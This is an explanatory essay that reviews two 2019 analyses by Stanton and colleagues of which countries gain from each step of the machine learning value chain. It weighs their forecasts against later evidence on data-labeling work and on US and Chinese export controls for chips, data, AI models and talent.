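In the second half of 2019, Stanton published two pieces about which countries would gain from machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers make predictions from patterns they find in data, without explicit rules. In August, she and five co-authors published *What the Machine Learning Value Chain Means for Geopolitics*, which divided the making of a machine learning product into five steps and estimated which countries led at each one. Her co-authors were Vivien Lung, who worked at Google; Nancy Zhang, an analyst at Cornerstone Research; Minori Ito, a Japanese diplomat; Steven Weber of Berkeley; and Katherine Charlet, who ran the Endowment's technology program.

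They began with estimates that AI was already contributing about $2 trillion to the world economy and could add as much as $16 trillion by 2030. Twenty-four governments had published national AI strategies. The two biggest spenders, China and the United States, were also protecting their data and technology. A 2017 Chinese law required foreign companies to keep data on Chinese customers inside the country, and the US government had blocked a Chinese investor from buying an American chipmaker.

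### Five steps from data to product

A value chain is the series of steps companies take to turn raw materials into something they can sell. Governments did not publish statistics on most of these steps, so the authors used proxy measures, which are things researchers can count in place of what they can't measure directly.

| Step | What companies do | Proxy measure | Leading figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
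| Data collection | Gather raw data from phones, sensors and other devices | Mobile device users | China 1.22 billion, India 0.44 billion |
| Data storage | Keep the data in data centers | Hyperscale data centers, the most advanced kind, with thousands of servers | United States 40%; China, Japan and the United Kingdom 20% together |
| Data preparation | Clean, format and label the data | Science and engineering graduates (2016); workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks (2018) | China 4.7 million graduates, India 2.6 million; 75% of Mechanical Turk workers in the United States |
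| Algorithm training | Configure an algorithm to make predictions | Graduates again; highly cited patents; sales of specialized chips | United States 28,031 highly cited patent families, Japan 6,221; US firms 100% of graphics processing unit (GPU) sales |
| Application development | Turn predictions into products | Mobile app developers | Asia and the Pacific 33%, Europe 30%, North America 29% |

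The count of mobile users shows where people produce data, but not who can use it. If someone in India searches for a train ticket on an American company's app, the American company holds the record. The figures also appear to add smartphone users to tablet users from a separate source, which would count anyone with both devices twice. The authors saw an opportunity for Africa to collect much more data, since it had only 29.7 mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 users against Europe's 93.6. African countries would gain from this only if their own companies or governments kept some control of the data.

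The authors describe the American 40% of data storage as centers located in the United States or owned by US companies, which are different things. They concede in a footnote that it is unclear who can benefit from data in an American-owned center abroad. The measure also counts buildings regardless of capacity. Brazil, the most interesting case, had a small share of the market. The authors credited its cheap electricity, at $0.13 per kilowatt-hour compared with $0.20 or more in Western Europe, and thought Argentina, South Africa and Indonesia might have a similar advantage.

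To prepare data, engineers and data scientists clean the raw data and convert them into tables, while less skilled "data labelers" classify examples by hand. For a program that learns to tell male faces from female ones, labelers first mark each face in a sample as male or female. Using graduates to estimate the number of data scientists assumes that a similar share of graduates enter the field everywhere, which the authors admit is imperfect. Mechanical Turk is a worse measure of labelers because it leaves out those who work for outsourcing companies or on other websites.

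At the training step, China held the most machine learning patents but only 691 of the highly cited patent families (groups of patents on the same invention). Patents collect citations over years, so this measure favors countries that started early. It is also hard to check, because Stanton and colleagues credit the patent chart to a bulletin about contract chip factories, probably by mistake.

US companies sold all GPUs in 2017 and 2018, and 96% of field-programmable gate arrays, another type of chip for machine learning, in 2016. But about 80% of the manufacturing in 2016 took place in Taiwan, South Korea and China. Taiwan made three times as much as the other two combined, or about 60% of the world total. Sales figures show which companies earn the money, but not how much those companies depend on factories in Taiwan.

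The app developer figures were already five years old when the paper came out. They count everyone who makes mobile apps, including many who may never have used machine learning. There was still good reason to consider this step, because an app collects data from its users, the data improve the algorithm, and a better algorithm makes the app more valuable.

### Fast movers and slow starters

"What the Machine Learning Value Chain Means for Geopolitics" sorted most countries into three groups by how much they were investing along that chain. China and the United States were "fast movers", which invested heavily in nearly every step. "Moderate movers" concentrated on particular steps. Germany, Japan and Taiwan focused on equipment such as data centers and supercomputers, while Australia and South Korea focused on research and education. Most developing countries were "slow starters" that had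 not yet invested much in any step, although Brazil had data centers and Kenya had unusually high internet use, at 83% of the population.

These groups aren't based on scores or cutoffs, so each country's place is a judgment. Taiwan's place is the most doubtful because, by the paper's own figures, Taiwan made most of the chips that algorithm training depended on. That gave it more influence over the fast movers than its label suggests.

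The authors saw the most immediate opportunities for countries that were slow to start in machine learning in data collection and data labeling. They advised governments to look for steps where they had an advantage, and development agencies to help them do so. No one had yet established what collection and labeling were worth, and the authors asked researchers to find out which step creates the most value. They noted that hardware may be obsolete after three years, while a data scientist can be useful for decades.

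They expected the machine learning economy to increase inequality both between and within countries. Over the previous quarter century, industrial globalization had widened gaps within countries but narrowed those between them. If talent and wealth gathered in a few countries, the others would fall further behind. Concentration in a few cities would make land and housing there more expensive and force people to move.

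### Why AI might not spread as factories did

In October, Weber and Stanton (2019) argued for this forecast more fully in *The World Isn't Ready for AI to Upend the Global Economy*. Manufacturing had spread because companies could move work to wherever it was done best, with little regard for borders. Poor countries could start with low-cost factories and work their way up. The economist Richard Baldwin called the resulting catch-up "the Great Convergence".

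Weber and Stanton thought governments would treat AI differently. A country that led in AI might gain a lasting advantage in productivity, and so would be less willing to share what it knew. AI also had military and intelligence uses, and governments were becoming wary of letting large data sets leave their countries.

They accepted that no one could contain the basic science. But a state could restrict exports of data, limit access to specialized hardware, and use visa rules to control the movement of the best researchers. It could also bring some technologies out of private companies and into the defense sector, though not easily or cheaply. They concluded that "no law of nature says that machine learning will diffuse across national borders".

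The leaders would then pull away, because early advantages build on themselves and a few very talented people matter so much. Weber and Stanton compared the result to the San Francisco Bay Area leaving rural California behind. They also warned the leading countries that those with no hope of competing might disrupt or attack them instead.

This argument largely omits how targeted countries respond to restrictions. A country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them, and one that cannot hire foreign researchers has a reason to train its own. Restrictions may therefore slow the spread of AI for some years but later produce more independent competitors.

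### Is data labeling a way in?

The two pieces, published two months apart, differ on labeling, though Stanton and Weber worked on both. The August piece described it as an opening for slow starters with an "especially low barrier to entry", since people can classify images without knowing English. The October piece called it "extremely low-value-add work" that anyone could do over the internet and that taught workers little they could use to design algorithms or products.

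These are largely two views of the same fact. Almost anyone can start labeling, so labelers are easy to replace and have little power to ask for more money. The August paper claimed only that the work was available, not that it would lead to better work. Even that is hard to reconcile with the paper's own measure, which put three-quarters of Mechanical Turk's workers in the United States and only 0.35% in the Philippines. Either people in poor countries had not found the work easy to enter, or the measure missed most of those who had.

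Later evidence suggests that it missed many. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany studied their own workplaces. The inquiry documents a workforce spread well beyond the American one that the August figures described, but it isn't a survey and can't be used to calculate a better percentage.

The October article has held up better on pay. Le Monde diplomatique's *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026) describes highly educated young people in Yaoundé, Cameroon's capital, who label data for international platforms for very low pay and without rights. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) reports on underpaid workers in Kenya behind large technology companies' AI models. A year later, Koebler (2026) reported in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that pay was still poor and that workers had formed the Data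 Labelers Association to fight for better treatment.

Reporters look for bad conditions, so these accounts do not establish what a typical labeler earns. Some training work pays well. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 openings, including work for coders and mathematicians, with median advertised pay of $50 an hour. A job board has an interest in making such work look attractive, and an advertised hourly rate does not show how much workers earn overall. But the listings do show that preparing data for AI is no longer always low-value work. Only 18% were open to applicants worldwide, so access to the better jobs depends partly on where people live.

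This evidence does not show whether labeling teaches people anything useful for more advanced work. Finding out would require following labelers over several years and comparing their careers with those of similar people who took other jobs. Low pay alone does not make labeling a bad choice for a worker whose alternatives pay less, but labeling is a weak basis for a national development plan, and Weber and Stanton's pessimism on that point seems right.

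### What governments have restricted since

Weber and Stanton named data, hardware and talent as things a state could withhold. Governments have since tried to control all three and have put the most effort into hardware.

The first US rule on advanced chips for China took effect on October 7, 2022, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). Chinese companies got around the controls by renting computing power from data centers in other countries. In November 2026 the US government moved to close this gap by requiring overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the effective date as November 19.

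The rule also requires case-by-case licenses for chip sales to five countries from which the US government thinks chips might reach China. Two of them are Brazil and Indonesia. The August paper used Brazil as its example of a country that entered the chain through cheap electricity, and suggested that Indonesia might do the same. The license requirement is not a ban, but a developing country with cheap power may now also need American permission before it can host advanced AI chips.

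Congress may restrict chip exports further. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on December 3 that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills for the annual defense package. One would bar sales of Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would require companies to track where exported chips go, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that Beijing had already objected in July, when the measures moved toward the defense bill. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China despite the existing controls.

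On October 16, 2026, China proposed controls of its own in a draft covering 23 AI technologies, described in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI models trained on Chinese "core data", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). This goes further than the data restrictions Weber and Stanton described. A government can keep data inside the country and still lose much of its value if a company trains a model on it and sends the model abroad. The draft also covers hardware, including the design of some advanced AI chips, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports.

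Other models would need a license if they took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranked in the world's top ten, according to 荣 (2026) in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*.

Talent has been harder to keep. Manus, a Chinese company that makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. 荣 recounts that Chinese regulators began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and that Manus abandoned it in August. Although the staff had already left China, Beijing could still decide who owned their work. Weber and Stanton had thought of visas as the means of control, but in this case a review of foreign investment had more effect.

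China's growing caution supports their view that countries guard a technology more closely as it becomes more valuable. In July, Yang (2026) reported in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs after Kimi K3* that Beijing was considering tighter export controls after the Chinese model Kimi K3 won a benchmark comparison.

Chinese companies still compete near the front despite the restrictions. American chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, according to AsiaOne, but Chinese rivals are finding workarounds to narrow the gap. 荣 counts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, among the world's top ten. This is consistent with the August paper, which put both countries in the top group.

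The availability of such models is the strongest evidence against the October article. Weber and Stanton expected the basic science to spread, but companies now release finished models that took enormous resources to train. China's draft exempts technology already made public through open-source release, as well as access through apps and websites. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that China would promote its open-source models abroad and help other countries develop AI (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). However, downloading a Chinese model does not give a country chips, researchers or an AI company's profits, and the ability to use AI has spread much further than the ability to make it.

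It is harder to tell whether incomes have diverged as predicted in both pieces, because wars, debts and commodity prices also affect national incomes. Separating AI's effect from theirs would take careful work.

### What the five steps leave out

The chain in the August paper begins with data and treats chips as something a company buys at the fourth step. Some of the strongest controls now apply earlier in the chain, to the machines that make the chips. Geopolitechs describes how US rules stopped ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, from selling their advanced equipment to Chinese customers. One of the bills before Congress would tighten these rules further. The August paper does not mention the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

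Raw materials come even earlier in the chain. On October 9, 2025, China announced that exporters would need a license for any product in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, with closer scrutiny for advanced chips and AI, according to DIGITIMES's *Beijing tightens tech controls, linking rare earths to AI and national security*. China later paused the controls as trade relations improved, but the law firm Pillsbury (2025) noted that their legal framework remained in place. A country could therefore be weak at all five steps and still interrupt the whole chain.

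Energy appears in the paper only as a cost of storing data. Training and running models also takes electricity, and a low price is little help if the supply is unreliable. Even labeling data depends on a reliable supply, as Boris's café and its generator illustrate.

The paper describes companies that collected and labeled data for a particular purpose, such as recognizing faces, and then built a product from the result. Its largest omission, which could hardly have been avoided in 2019, is the large general-purpose models that companies now train and let others build on. With this approach, fewer companies do the training, but a developer in a slow-starting country can begin at the last step, with no data center or labeled data of their own.

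That is a more promising opportunity than labeling, because the developer makes a product and can learn from its users. But the developer depends on whoever supplies the model. The supplier can end access over the internet, although a downloaded copy keeps working. AsiaOne reports that in July 2026 Chinese authorities discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.
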